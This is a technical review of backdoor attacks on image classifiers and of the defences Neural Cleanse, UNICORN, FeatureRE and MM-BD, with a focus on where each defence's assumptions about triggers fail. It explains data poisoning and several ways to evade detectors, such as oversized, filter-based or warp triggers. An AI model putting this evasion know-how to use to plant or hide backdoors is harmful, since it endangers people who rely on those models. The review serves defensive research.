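# What backdoor defences assume about triggers and model access, and what happens when the assumptions fail

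## What a backdoor is and what a defender is assumed to have

A backdoor is a behaviour hidden in a machine-learning model that appears only when an input contains a trigger, a pattern or change that an attacker has chosen in advance. On all other inputs the model works as its owner expects. Most research on backdoors concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed set of classes. The attacker usually wants the classifier to assign any picture with the trigger to one class, called the target class. Researchers first demonstrated such attacks on deep neural networks in 2017 and published the first defences a year later. Most defences since then assume something about what the trigger looks like or how much of the model the defender can see.

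### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues trained a network to distinguish 43 kinds of German traffic sign in colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, and gave it a backdoor using the method from Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg's *BadNets* (2017). They picked a target class at random, stamped a white square of 4 by 4 pixels on the bottom right corner of some training images, changed the labels of those images to the target class, and trained the network on the stamped and clean images together. Across their experiments, stamped images made up 10% to 20% of the training data. The network put 97.40% of stamped test images in the target class. It classified 96.51% of clean images correctly, compared with 96.83% for a network trained in the same way without the stamped images. A buyer who tests the network on ordinary signs is unlikely to notice the difference,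 because they have no clean version of the network to compare it with.

Ordinary training is enough to plant the backdoor. It adjusts the network's weights to make the total error as small as possible over both groups of images:

total error = Σ L(f(x), y) over clean images + Σ L(f(x′), t) over stamped images

Here f is the network, L the error on one image, y the right label and t the target class. The stamped images show many different signs and share little besides the white square, so the easiest way to fit their labels is to predict t whenever the square is present. Clean images do not contain the square, so this rule barely affects how the network classifies them. Gu and colleagues found evidence of such a rule inside a network for U.S. traffic signs. Three groups of neurons in one of its last layers fired only when the trigger was present. They also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a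 real stop sign near their office, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

An attacker can plant a backdoor without running the training. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) added around 50 doctored images to a face-recognition dataset of about 600,000, without knowing the model or the rest of the data. The trained model then classified more than 90% of images with the trigger as the identity they had chosen.

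### Size, shape and transparency in one array

Wang and colleagues describe the stamping of a trigger with one formula:

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

The clean image is x, and Δ is an image of the same size that holds the trigger's colours. The mask m has one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how much of that pixel's colour the trigger replaces. The multiplication is done pixel by pixel, with the same mask value for red, green and blue.

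For the white square, the mask m is 1 on sixteen pixels and 0 on the other 1,008. The size of the trigger is the sum of the mask, here 16, or about 1.6% of the image. Its shape is the outline of the entries above zero. Its transparency is one minus the mask value at those entries, so the square is 0% transparent. If the sixteen entries are lowered to 0.1, the square becomes 90% transparent, and a white trigger (brightness 255) raises a pixel of brightness 100 only to 115.5.

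The sum of the mask combines size and transparency in one number, so any defence that measures triggers by this sum can't separate the two. The faint square has a sum of 1.6. A picture laid over the whole image at 90% transparency has a sum of 102.4, more than six times that of the opaque sticker, although a person would spot the sticker first.

An attacker can also change the mask between training and use. Chen and colleagues blended a pair of sunglasses into 57 training faces at a mask value of 0.2, faint enough to be hard to see, and then attacked with the glasses fully opaque. The success rate was again over 90%.

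Papers use "transparency" in opposite senses. Gao, Xu and colleagues' *STRIP* (2019) is a defence that blends each incoming image with other images and checks whether the prediction changes. In that paper, 0% transparency means opaque and 90% means almost invisible. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) sets an overlay to "10%" transparency. This appears to refer to a mask value of 0.1, which is 90% transparency in the *STRIP* sense.

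### Families of trigger

An opaque patch, such as the white square, replaces a few pixels. A blended overlay mixes a faint picture into the whole image; Chen and colleagues used a Hello Kitty cartoon. An image filter recolours the photograph. *ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) tested two Instagram filters as triggers, one yellowish and one close to black and white. A warp bends the image slightly, moving what is already there without adding anything. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) made its warps by smoothing a small grid of random displacements over the picture. Sample-specific noise differs from one image to the next. Li, Li and colleagues trained a network to hide a short string of text in each picture as invisible noise.

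The patch formula describes patches and overlays with one m and one Δ for all images. It cannot do this for filters, warps or sample-specific noise, because the change at each pixel depends on the original image. This matters for trigger inversion, the search for an input change that sends many inputs to one class, because the usual form of the search looks for a single m and Δ. *ABS* had dealt with simple filters two years before Nguyen and Tran wrote that all earlier defences assumed image patches, so their claim is slightly too strong.

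Some researchers have argued that faint, spread-out triggers are not worth worrying about. Guo, Li and Liu (2021), in *AEVA*, allow only 0 and 1 in the mask and give a reason. Write φ for the probability of the target class. If m is small everywhere, then

φ(x′) ≈ φ(x) + m·(Δ − x)·∇φ(x)

where ∇φ, the gradient, is the rate at which φ changes with each pixel. A tiny change to the image has to produce a large jump in φ, so the gradient must be large. A model with so large a gradient, they argue, would also change its answers under slight random noise, and nobody could use it.

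The last step looks weak, because a gradient can be steep in the direction of the trigger and shallow in almost every other direction, and random noise seldom points along the trigger. *WaNet* offers suggestive evidence of this. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the warp used as the trigger sent 99.55% of images to the target class, yet the same network classified 93.55% of images correctly under randomly altered warps, against 94.15% with no warp. Nguyen and Tran trained the network to do this by applying altered warps to a fifth of the training images and keeping their correct labels.

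In a test with human inspectors, Nguyen and Tran's warped images passed as genuine 38.6% of the time, compared with 8.7% for patched images and 1.4% for blended ones. But attackers may not need triggers that are hard to notice. Gao and colleagues argue that most classifiers run without a person checking the inputs, and that sunglasses or graffiti wouldn't arouse suspicion anyway.

### Which inputs a backdoor affects, and how to score it

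The white square creates an all-to-one backdoor, which sends images of every class to the same target. An all-to-all backdoor gives each class its own target. In the digit-recognition version by Gu and colleagues, the model was made to classify a triggered image of digit *i* as *i* + 1, and it did so for more than 99% of triggered images. A source-specific backdoor responds only when the trigger is on an image from certain classes. Gao and colleagues built one on CIFAR-10 with seven source classes and "horse" as the target. With the trigger added, the model classified 98.20% of source-class images as horses, but only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks, which were not source classes.

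Two numbers describe the attack. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary images that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered images that receive the attacker's chosen output. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) rightly excludes images of the target class from the attack success rate. If they were included, a perfectly accurate classifier with no backdoor would score 10% with ten equally common classes and 50% with two, because it would correctly assign those images to the target class.

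Two more numbers describe a detector that screens inputs. The false acceptance rate is the share of triggered inputs it lets through, and the false rejection rate is the share of clean inputs it blocks. Lowering one tends to raise the other. On handwritten digits with a small square trigger, *STRIP* let through 0.75% of triggered images when Gao and colleagues set it to block 3% of clean ones, and 1.85% when they set it to block 1%. A real defender can use clean images to set the false rejection rate, but has no triggered images with which to measure the resulting false acceptance rate.

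### What the defender can see

A defender who has the model's weights can compute exact gradients, search efficiently for a possible trigger, and inspect individual neurons. *Neural Cleanse* and *ABS* both need the weights. Researchers call this white-box access, though *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 183 defence papers, reserves the term for a defender who also has the training data.

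Black-box access means the defender can only send inputs and read outputs. If the outputs are probabilities, the defender can estimate a gradient by making many slight changes to an image and measuring how each one changes the probability of some class. *STRIP* doesn't need a gradient, since it only measures how much the probabilities vary across copies of one image blended with other images.

If the model returns only a label, most small changes to an image have no visible effect, because the label changes only when the image crosses the boundary between two classes. *AEVA* works under this restriction, with 40 clean images per class. *DeBackdoor* (2025) checks a model before deployment with black-box access and little data, and notes that most earlier work does not operate under these limits.

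The most limited defender makes no extra queries to the model. In *BDFirewall*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) assume a user who can only clean each image before sending it off, with a small set of clean images as a guide. They rule out extra queries because of the cost. In *STRIP*, Gao and colleagues used 100 blended copies per image in their main tests. Ten were enough for traffic signs, but a user who pays for each prediction would still pay for eleven predictions instead of one.

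### Who holds the weights

Machine learning as a service (MLaaS) means two different things in this literature. Gu and colleagues use it for outsourced training. The user sends a network design and training data to a company, which returns trained weights. The user accepts the weights if their accuracy on privately held images is high enough. The user can run any white-box test on the weights but never receives the poisoned training set, and so can't use methods that search training data for doctored images.

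Li, Zhu and colleagues use the same term, MLaaS, for a prediction interface, where the provider keeps the model on its own servers and the user sends images and gets answers. They say that existing defences can't be used in this setting because those defences need white-box access. That is correct for white-box defences behind a prediction interface, but a customer who outsources training can run *Neural Cleanse* with some clean images and a graphics processor.

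In federated learning, many clients train on their own private data and send model updates to a server, which combines them into one shared model. A malicious client can train on triggered images and send the resulting update. The server holds the shared model's weights but none of the data. Under secure aggregation, the server can learn only the sum of the updates, so it cannot inspect any single client's contribution.

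### Four assumptions

Most of the defences above lean on at least one of these:

- Access: the defender can read the weights and compute gradients. Trigger inversion as in *Neural Cleanse* and neuron scanning as in *ABS* rely on this.
- Size and shape: the trigger is a compact patch, the same on every image. Trigger inversion that looks for the smallest possible mask relies on this.
- Number of classes: there are enough classes for an infected one to stand out from the rest, and few enough to search them all. Defences that compare classes and flag the outlier rely on this.
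- Transparency: the trigger is strong enough to dominate the image it sits on. Filters that inspect incoming images rely on this, whether they hunt for a suspicious region or blend the image with others.

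## Neural Cleanse and the assumption of a small patch

Wang and colleagues published *Neural Cleanse* in 2019 as a general way to find a backdoor in a trained network without seeing the poisoned data. *Practical Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning Systems* (Yao, 2020), a dissertation by one of the method's developers, notes that it became the standard baseline for later defences and is part of an open-source security library led by IBM. Neural Cleanse also turned attackers' habit of using small triggers into a mathematical assumption that its detector relies on.

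### Why a small trigger gives a backdoor away

A single change, applied to every image, can make a clean traffic-sign classifier label all other signs as stop signs only if it outweighs the features that identify each sign, so it usually has to cover a good part of the image. In a backdoored network, a much smaller change is enough, because the network has already learned to output the target class when the trigger is present. Wang and colleagues call this a shortcut into the target class.

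Write δ(i) for the smallest change that sends images of all other classes to class i, measured by the sum of the mask. Write |T| for the size of the trigger, measured the same way. If t is the target class, the defence relies on

δ(t) ≤ |T| ≪ δ(i) for every other class i

A trigger that works on all images is one of the changes that send every image to t, so it can't be smaller than the smallest such change, and δ(t) ≤ |T|. No such argument supports |T| ≪ δ(i). Wang and colleagues justify it by arguing that an attacker who wants stealth would keep the trigger "reasonably small to avoid detection".

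The inequality gives only an upper bound on δ(t). When the trigger is large, this bound is high, so the defence is not guaranteed to find anything unusual. It may still succeed if the network also responds to a smaller change.

### The search for a mask

*Neural Cleanse* estimates δ(i) by treating each class in turn as a possible target. For class i it looks for the mask m and colours Δ that minimise

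L(f(x′), i) + λ·|m|, over the clean images x

The first term is the classification loss, which is low when the network assigns the stamped images x′ to class i. The second is a weight λ times the L1 norm of the mask, which is the sum of its entries. Triggers in the early attacks had masks of only 0s and 1s, but the search lets each entry take any value from 0 to 1. This makes the objective differentiable, so the defender can optimise m and Δ by gradient descent.

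The weight λ balances the two terms. The search returns a needlessly large mask if λ is too low, and a mask too small to move images into class i if λ is too high. Wang and colleagues adjust λ as the search runs so that more than 99% of the clean images end up in class i.

Because of this adjustment, the search finds a working trigger for nearly every class, infected or not. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) reports this result for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, after users had adapted it by learning new text prompts. The recovered triggers worked on more than 99% of images for both clean and backdoored classes. The paper counts this as a failure of *Neural Cleanse*, which seems harsh, since the method compares the sizes of the masks rather than success rates.

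### The anomaly index

A network with N classes yields N masks, and the defender has to decide whether one of them is abnormally small. Wang and colleagues use the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD), because a few extreme values barely move either of them. The MAD is the median distance of the mask sums from their own median. For a class whose mask has sum s,

anomaly index = |s − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

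The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the values follow a normal distribution. *Neural Cleanse* flags a class if its index exceeds 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. It ignores unusually large masks because they mean only that the class is hard to reach.

For example, a network with seven classes might have mask sums of 15, 80, 90, 100, 110, 120 and 130. The median is 100. The distances from it are 85, 20, 10, 0, 10, 20 and 30, and their median is 20. The smallest mask has an index of 85 / (1.4826 × 20), or 2.87, which is above the threshold of 2, so the defence flags its class. If the attacker had used a larger trigger and the smallest mask had a sum of 60, the index would be 1.35 and the network would pass. Any sum above about 41 would escape detection.

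Wang and colleagues interpret an index above 2 as a probability of more than 95% that the class is an outlier. This overstates the evidence, because the defence tests every class and flags the model if any one of them exceeds 2. If the mask sums of 43 clean classes were independent and normally distributed, the chance of at least one falling that far below the median would be about 63%. Real mask sums can't go below zero and needn't follow a normal distribution, so the true rate could be much lower. The threshold of 2 is still only a rule of thumb, and Yao concedes that a defender may have to recalibrate it for a different system.

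### Six infected networks

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks. They trained four themselves, using a white square in the bottom right corner of the image as the trigger. The other two came from the developers of the Trojan Attack, which designs a trigger to excite chosen neurons strongly and then retrains the network to link those neurons to the target class. One had a square trigger, and the other had a watermark of text and a symbol.

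| Network | Classes | Trigger's share of image | Sum of trigger's mask | Sum of recovered mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10 | 2.0% | 16 | 12.00 |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 43 | 1.6% | 16 | 14.71 |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 1.0% | 25 | 22.79 |
| PubFig (faces of public figures) | 65 | 1.1% | 576 | 171.11 |
| Trojan Square (faces) | 2,622 | 6.9% | 3,481 | 311.24 |
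| Trojan Watermark (faces) | 2,622 | 7.2% | 3,598 | 574.24 |

All six backdoored networks had an anomaly index above 3, and the clean versions all stayed below 2. The separation held when Wang and colleagues ran the search on half of the test images instead of the training images, which is closer to the data a customer would have. *Neural Cleanse* also flagged the correct target class every time, but it wrongly flagged 23 other classes in YouTube Face and one in Trojan Square.

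In every row the recovered mask is smaller than the trigger, as the inequality predicts. But no trigger in this set covers much more than 7% of the image, so the results show how the defence performs when its assumption holds.

### How large a square can grow

To find how large a trigger Neural Cleanse could detect, Wang and colleagues used the same traffic-sign network and enlarged the white square from 4 by 4 pixels to 16 by 16, a quarter of the image. The mask recovered for the target class grew with the square. When the square was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about 19% of the image, the mask's sum could no longer be distinguished from the sums for the clean classes, and the anomaly index fell below 2.

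The largest triggers Wang and colleagues could detect covered 39% of the image on YouTube Face and 18% on MNIST. The limit depends on the clean classes. If it takes a large change to turn every face into one particular face, a fairly large trigger still looks small by comparison. Changing any digit into a 7 takes fewer pixels, so a trigger must be smaller to stand out. They link the limit to the number of classes, arguing that more classes mean larger masks for the clean ones. Their own figures fit that loosely, since the limit for 43 kinds of sign was hardly higher than for ten digits. How different the classes look from one another probably matters at least as much.

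An attacker can exceed the limit by any amount. In *Semantic Host-free Trojan Attack* (2021), the trigger is a full-size picture, which corresponds to a mask of 1 at every pixel. *Neural Cleanse* never identified the attacker's target class in that paper's tests on traffic signs and CIFAR-10.

A trigger below the size limit may still escape detection. In *TABOR*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment on the same traffic-sign data with a similar network. Their triggers were white squares and Firefox logos from 6 by 6 to 14 by 14 pixels, placed in corners and within the size range where Wang and colleagues had reported success. *Neural Cleanse* often missed the backdoor, and it raised a false alarm on a clean network. On larger photographs from ImageNet, the recovered mask never covered more than 13.5% of the real trigger, and in three cases it covered none of it.

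These results are hard to reconcile with the original ones. Guo and colleagues were promoting a rival defence, so their results call for some caution, but the cause they suggest is plausible. The objective has many local minima, and a search can settle in one unrelated to the planted trigger. In their size test, Wang and colleagues averaged the anomaly index over ten rounds, and an average above 2 can include individual rounds below 2.

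The network's depth matters too. In *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) deliberately chose conditions under which *Neural Cleanse* should work. Their triggers were a white square on CIFAR-10 and a white triangle on traffic signs, each covering 3.5% of the image. On each dataset, they trained clean and backdoored versions of four large networks with 19 to 152 layers. *Neural Cleanse* classified both versions correctly in only one of the eight cases, the 19-layer network on CIFAR-10. It flagged both versions in two cases and neither in the other five. They suggest that deeper networks represent images more abstractly, which makes the trigger harder to recover from the pixels. They still judged *Neural Cleanse* the most robust of the three detectors they examined.

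*DF-LoGiT* (2026) describes a trigger designed to exploit the search. The backdoor is in a vision transformer, an image classifier that processes a picture as a sequence of small tiles, and it responds only when at least two of three trigger parts occur together. The standard search returned dense masks that worked for arbitrary classes, so ranking them by size became useless. When the search was limited to 2% of the pixels, it returned compact masks that did not work, so limiting the mask's size is not enough to fix the method.

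*Neural Cleanse* measures a trigger's size by summing the values of its mask, so whether a transparent overlay across the whole image counts as large depends on how faint it is. Qiu and colleagues, however, state that such an overlay trivially defeats the method. On a traffic-sign image, an overlay at 90% transparency has about the same sum as an opaque square of 10 by 10 pixels, which Wang and colleagues could detect. At 80% transparency the sum is 204.8, slightly more than that of the 14 by 14 square at the limit of detection. A fainter overlay should therefore be easier to catch, provided that the search finds it. Results in *CLIP-Inspector* hint at this. With a blended trigger, the mask recovered for the backdoored class had a sum of about 575, against 9,875 in the comparison with a clean model.

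### Shape matters less than it seems

Wang and colleagues also kept the trigger small but varied its appearance. They replaced the white square with a square of randomly coloured pixels in the four networks they had trained, and detected all four backdoors. They also tried triangles and checkerboards on traffic signs, and again detected the backdoors.

This is because the objective in *Neural Cleanse* penalises only the sum of the mask m. A checkerboard of sixteen scattered pixels gets the same penalty as a solid 4 by 4 square, and the colours in the pattern Δ are not penalised. The method needs the trigger to have few pixels and the same pixels to work on every image. The pixels don't have to touch, although people often describe *Neural Cleanse* as assuming a patch.

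The recovered trigger doesn't have to resemble the planted one either. In the four networks with white squares, the two were in the same place and looked roughly alike. In the two Trojan Attack networks, the recovered trigger appeared elsewhere in the image, looked different and was smaller by a factor of eleven for the square and six for the watermark. Wang and colleagues think this happens because the attack, by forcing a few neurons to respond strongly, also disturbs others, so that a wide range of patterns activate the backdoor and the search finds the smallest.

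A trigger covering 7% of the image left a shortcut covering about 1%, which happened to help detection but made repair harder. Wang and colleagues tried to disable the Trojan Square backdoor by switching off the neurons that responded most to the recovered trigger. With 30% of the neurons in one layer off, the recovered trigger worked only 10.1% of the time, but the attacker's original trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. Retraining the network on images that carried the recovered trigger and their correct labels worked better, cutting the original trigger's success rate to 3.7%.

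Physical objects fit the assumption of a fixed set of pixels even less well. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) photographed ten volunteers wearing everyday objects and trained face-recognition networks with those objects as triggers. *Neural Cleanse* flagged 60% of the networks with coloured dot stickers as the trigger and 30% of those with white tape. It flagged none of those with a bandana or either of two temporary tattoos, though all of these triggers worked at least 98% of the time on the main network design.

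The bandana is large, so the size limit can explain why Neural Cleanse missed it. The tattoos, however, are about as small as earrings. Neural Cleanse probably missed them because a tattoo shifts, tilts and changes brightness from one photograph to the next, even though it stays in one place on the face, and the search has to cover all those positions with one mask. The limit on detectable size may also have been low because the model had only ten people to tell apart.

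### Filters and facial expressions

*FaceHack* (Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos, 2020) used triggers that are part of the face itself. Four were filters from the photo-editing application FaceApp, which make a person look older, make them look younger, add make-up or add a smile. The other four were real expressions: a natural smile, arched eyebrows, narrowed eyes and a slightly open mouth. The filters altered between 78% and 88% of the image.

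That alone puts them far above the sizes *Neural Cleanse* can handle. (Its limit is 18% on MNIST and 39% on YouTube Face; Sarkar and colleagues mistakenly give the 39% figure for MNIST.) The stamping formula, x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ, also can't describe a filter, whatever its size. Suppose the same pixel has a brightness of 180 in two portraits. In one it lies at the corner of an eye, where the ageing filter draws a wrinkle and darkens it to 140. In the other it lies on smooth cheek, and the filter leaves it at 180. The formula has to give the same output both times, so no choice of m and Δ can reproduce the filter.

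The same goes for a smile, which moves the corners of the mouth between positions that depend on the person and the pose. The formula can only approximate a filter with a flat tint, which pulls every pixel partway towards one colour. For a tint with a mask value of 0.3 on a traffic-sign image, the mask values would sum to 307, well past the limit of detection.

If no mask can describe the trigger, |T| is undefined and the inequality sets no upper bound on δ(t). The search could still find a compact substitute, as it did with the Trojan Attack, but it did not in *FaceHack*. Sarkar and colleagues ran the published code on eight backdoored networks, and it identified the wrong target class in seven. It identified the right class for the network whose trigger was arched eyebrows, but the recovered trigger worked on only 10% of images. Each network distinguished ten people, so one correct answer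 in eight is about what guessing would produce. The recovered triggers looked like random noise.

The experiment is weaker evidence than the count makes it seem, because the filter backdoors worked on only one source class and the standard search looks for a change that works on all of them. *Neural Cleanse* might have missed those four even if the trigger had been a small sticker. Wang and colleagues had proposed a version for source-specific backdoors that searches every pair of source and target classes, and had tried it on MNIST.

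The four expression backdoors applied to all classes, so they are a fairer test, though a small one. Sarkar and colleagues had about 20 training images per person and ten triggered test images per network. At the higher of two poisoning rates, the backdoors worked on six to nine of those ten images. The recovered triggers also worked on at most half of the images, although the search is meant to find triggers that work on more than 99%. The search may have failed to converge because it had so little data. The argument from the formula is a stronger reason to think *Neural Cleanse* is unreliable here.

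### Whether anyone would notice

Wang and colleagues acknowledged the size limit but argued that a larger trigger is generally more obvious to people. They added that attackers might find ways to make triggers larger without making them more obvious, and left that to future work. Their argument holds in practice only if a large mask produces a visible change, the change looks suspicious, and someone is looking.

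A trigger can have a large mask and still be inconspicuous. *Pick your Poison* (2023) gives the example of natural reflections, like those in a photograph taken through a window. The picture still looks close to the original, but the mask has a large L1 norm. The backdoor then passes the test even if the search reconstructs the trigger correctly, because *Neural Cleanse* checks only the trigger's size.

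Sarkar and colleagues tried to measure how noticeable their filters were. They reduced each picture to a 64-bit code of the kind search engines use to find near-duplicates, and compared the codes before and after filtering. By one such measure, the filtered faces were 94% to 97% similar to the originals, compared with 84% for faces with purple sunglasses added. This shows that the filters preserve a picture's overall structure, but people may still notice them, and the artificial smile, with its white teeth, is plain to see.

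A trigger's visibility matters less when the trigger has an innocent explanation. Many people put filters on their profile pictures, so a dating-site moderator who noticed one would have no reason to remove it. Officers at a passport gate may ask a traveller to take off a hat or glasses, but a smile or a raised eyebrow is ordinary behaviour.

Gao and colleagues pointed out that often nobody is looking at the images. A dating site sorts profile pictures automatically so that staff don't have to look at each one, and an automated border gate exists to reduce the number of officers. A customer who outsources training doesn't see the poisoned images either, and so misses another chance to spot the trigger. If a company collects and labels its own data, its staff may well notice hundreds of faces with the same sticker and the wrong name. They are less likely to notice hundreds of smiles, although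 the wrong names could still reveal the attack.

The reply is most convincing for the trigger that Wang and colleagues enlarged. Even if nobody noticed an opaque white square over a quarter of a road sign in the images from a car's camera, drivers and road crews would see it on the sign itself, and somebody would probably report it.

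## Defences that search for triggers of any shape

*Neural Cleanse* can't recover a filter or a warp, because no single mask and colour pattern describes what these triggers do to every picture. From 2022 onwards, researchers tried to remove this restriction. Some searched over more kinds of change, while others looked for the backdoor's side effects in the network's outputs instead of the trigger. They still had to tell a planted backdoor from the ordinary ways of fooling a network, so each method replaced the assumption that the trigger is a patch with a new one.

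### A small mask in a different space

A change that affects many pixels can be small in another representation of the same image. For example, a faint ripple across a whole picture alters nearly every pixel, but it changes only a few coefficients in the picture's Fourier transform, which represents the picture as a sum of waves. A search for a small mask could therefore work on the coefficients even if it failed on the pixels.

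Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, built this idea into the stamping formula:

x′ = φ⁻¹((1 − m)·φ(x) + m·t)

Here φ converts the image into the other representation and φ⁻¹ converts it back. The mask m and the trigger's content t are defined in that representation. If φ leaves the image unchanged, the formula is the same as the one in *Neural Cleanse*.

The defender doesn't know which representation makes the attacker's trigger small, so the search has to find φ as well as m and t. UNICORN replaces φ with a neural network, P, and the inverse of φ with another, Q, and trains both during the search. P processes the whole image, so it can treat two equally bright pixels differently. The ageing filter in *FaceHack* also does this, but a fixed pixel mask cannot.

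This freedom creates a problem of its own. Two trainable networks could probably turn most images into something that a clean classifier also puts in the wrong class. UNICORN therefore minimises the classification loss for each suspected target class under four constraints:

- Q must undo P almost exactly.
- The mask may cover at most 10% of the new representation.
- The changed image must look like the original, with a score above 0.85 on a standard index of visual similarity that gives identical images a score of 1.
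- The trigger must decide the output whatever else the image contains.

To enforce the last constraint, UNICORN splits the classifier at its last convolutional layer, near the output, and looks for a small share of that layer's activations that carry the trigger's effect. If those activations are kept from a triggered image and the rest are taken from an unrelated image, the network should still choose the target class. When Wang, Mei and colleagues removed this constraint, the average success rate of the recovered triggers on one network design fell from 94.25% to 64.56%.

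UNICORN's evaluation covered eight attacks on CIFAR-10 and a 200-class subset of ImageNet: a yellow patch, a blended picture, a sine wave, three Instagram filters, the WaNet warp, and a reduction in the number of colours. With ten clean images per class, the recovered triggers worked on 95.60% of test images on average. This figure does not measure how often UNICORN can tell a backdoored network from a clean one.

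The detection test was narrower, covering one network design on CIFAR-10, with 20 clean and 20 backdoored networks for each of three attacks. UNICORN flagged a network if a recovered trigger for any class worked more than 90% of the time. It correctly classified 95.0% of the networks for the patch, 97.5% for a filter and 92.5% for the warp. *Neural Cleanse* scored 95.0%, 52.5% and 67.5%, and guessing would score 50%.

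*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which reviews the U.S. research programme that funded this work, calls UNICORN "a robust solution" and cites the 95.60%. This is too generous, because UNICORN still assumes a small mask, although in a space that it chooses. It also assumes that the trigger leaves the picture looking much the same, which rules out the full-size picture in *Semantic Host-free Trojan Attack*. UNICORN could detect that backdoor only by finding a subtler change that also activates it.

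### A mask over neurons

The same group had already tried searching for triggers inside the network in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022). Because a trigger works whatever the image shows, they reasoned that some neurons should take nearly the same values for every triggered image, and that those values should determine the output. They describe the trigger's activations as orthogonal to the others, meaning that changing one set does not affect the other.

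Their method, FeatureRE, divides the classifier into a part A, up to the last convolutional layer, and the remainder B. For class i it trains a network F that alters images, and looks for a mask m over the activations, to minimise

L(B((1 − m)·a + m·t), i), where a = A(x) and t is the average of m·A(F(x))

The activations a come from a clean image, and t holds the values that altered images produce inside the mask. The loss is low if pasting t into the activations of other images makes the network choose class i. The altered images must stay close to the originals, and their activations inside the mask may vary only slightly. The mask may cover at most 5% of the activations, so this method also assumes that a small share of them is enough to trigger the backdoor.

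FeatureRE flags a network if the pasted values send more than 80% of images to the class. On CIFAR-10, again with 20 clean and 20 backdoored networks per attack, its accuracy was 98% for patches, 93% for a filter, 93% for warps and 95% for input-aware triggers, which differ from one image to the next. K-arm, a faster search for patches, scored 100%, 50%, 73% and 55% on the same four attacks. FeatureRE also detected nine of ten networks with all-to-all backdoors, where an outlier test has no clean class to use for comparison.

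An attacker who controls the training can work against the assumption. When Wang, Mei and colleagues trained networks to mix the trigger's activations with the ordinary ones, FeatureRE's accuracy fell to 65%. The mixing also lowered the attack's success rate to 93.67%, compared with 99.98% for an ordinary patch backdoor, and reduced clean accuracy from 94.34% to 87.36%. A buyer might notice the seven-point loss, but only if they knew what accuracy to expect.

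Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, instead isolate the features that the network uses for its ordinary task. This still requires those features to be separable from the backdoor features.

### A large margin instead of a trigger

Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, made no attempt to recover a trigger. A classifier gives every class a score, called a logit, before it turns the scores into probabilities. The margin of a class is its score minus the highest score of any other class. MM-BD estimates the largest margin that any image at all could give to class c:

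r(c) = max over x of [g_c(x) − max over k ≠ c of g_k(x)]

Here g_c(x) is the score of class c on image x. The search starts from 30 images of random noise, changes each one step by step to raise the margin, and keeps the highest margin reached. It needs the network's weights but no clean images. It doesn't model the trigger as a mask or pattern, so it doesn't depend on assuming the right form for either.

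The target class should have an unusually large margin because the trigger is the same in every poisoned image, while birds or lorries vary. The network overfits to the repeated pattern. A simple linear model, in which the scores of an image and a trigger add up, shows the effect. Suppose training gives every image a margin of at least τ, and the trigger v moves an image x from class s to class t:

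g_s(x) − g_t(x) ≥ τ

g_t(x + v) − g_s(x + v) ≥ τ

Adding the two lines gives g_t(v) − g_s(v) ≥ 2τ. The trigger has to cancel the evidence for the true class and then add a full margin for the target. This argument makes a large margin plausible but doesn't guarantee it, because real networks are not linear and 2τ is only a lower bound.

MM-BD then checks whether the largest margin is an outlier. It fits a distribution H to the margins of the other classes and computes

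p = 1 − H(r_max)^(K − 1)

where K is the number of classes. It flags the network if p is below 0.05. Unlike the anomaly index in *Neural Cleanse*, the exponent allows for the number of classes tested. With ten classes, a margin at the 99th percentile of H gives p = 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 0.09, and the network passes.

Wang, Xiang and colleagues tested five triggers on CIFAR-10: a faint chessboard over the whole image, a single altered pixel, two opaque patches and a blended patch. MM-BD detected 90% to 100% of the backdoors whose trigger worked on images from every other class, and 77% to 90% of those whose trigger worked on images from only one. *Neural Cleanse* detected about a third of the blended patches. MM-BD also wrongly flagged four of 30 clean networks, well above the 5% rate its threshold is meant to give. Because CIFAR-10 has ten classes, MM-BD has only nine margins from which to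 estimate H.

The table shows how many backdoored CIFAR-10 networks each method detected when the trigger worked on images from every class except the target. The *Neural Cleanse* row comes from the UNICORN tests.

| Defence | Patch | Filter | Warp | Input-aware trigger | Clean networks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 19 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 8 of 20 | not tested | 1 of 20 |
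| UNICORN | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 | not tested | 1 of 20 |
| FeatureRE | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| MM-BD | 30 of 30 | not tested | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 4 of 30 |

Small differences between the rows mean little. In the MM-BD tests, *Neural Cleanse* wrongly flagged 13 of 30 clean networks, although these tests used the same dataset, network design and number of clean images per class as the UNICORN tests.

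MM-BD needs a backdoor to be strong to detect it reliably. In a clean-label attack, the attacker poisons only images of the target class and leaves their labels correct. MM-BD caught one of ten networks backdoored this way when the attack worked 11% of the time, six when it worked 65% of the time, and all ten when it worked 94% of the time. All-to-all backdoors defeat its outlier test because every class has an inflated margin. A clean network can also raise a false alarm if its training data contained far more images of one class than of the others.

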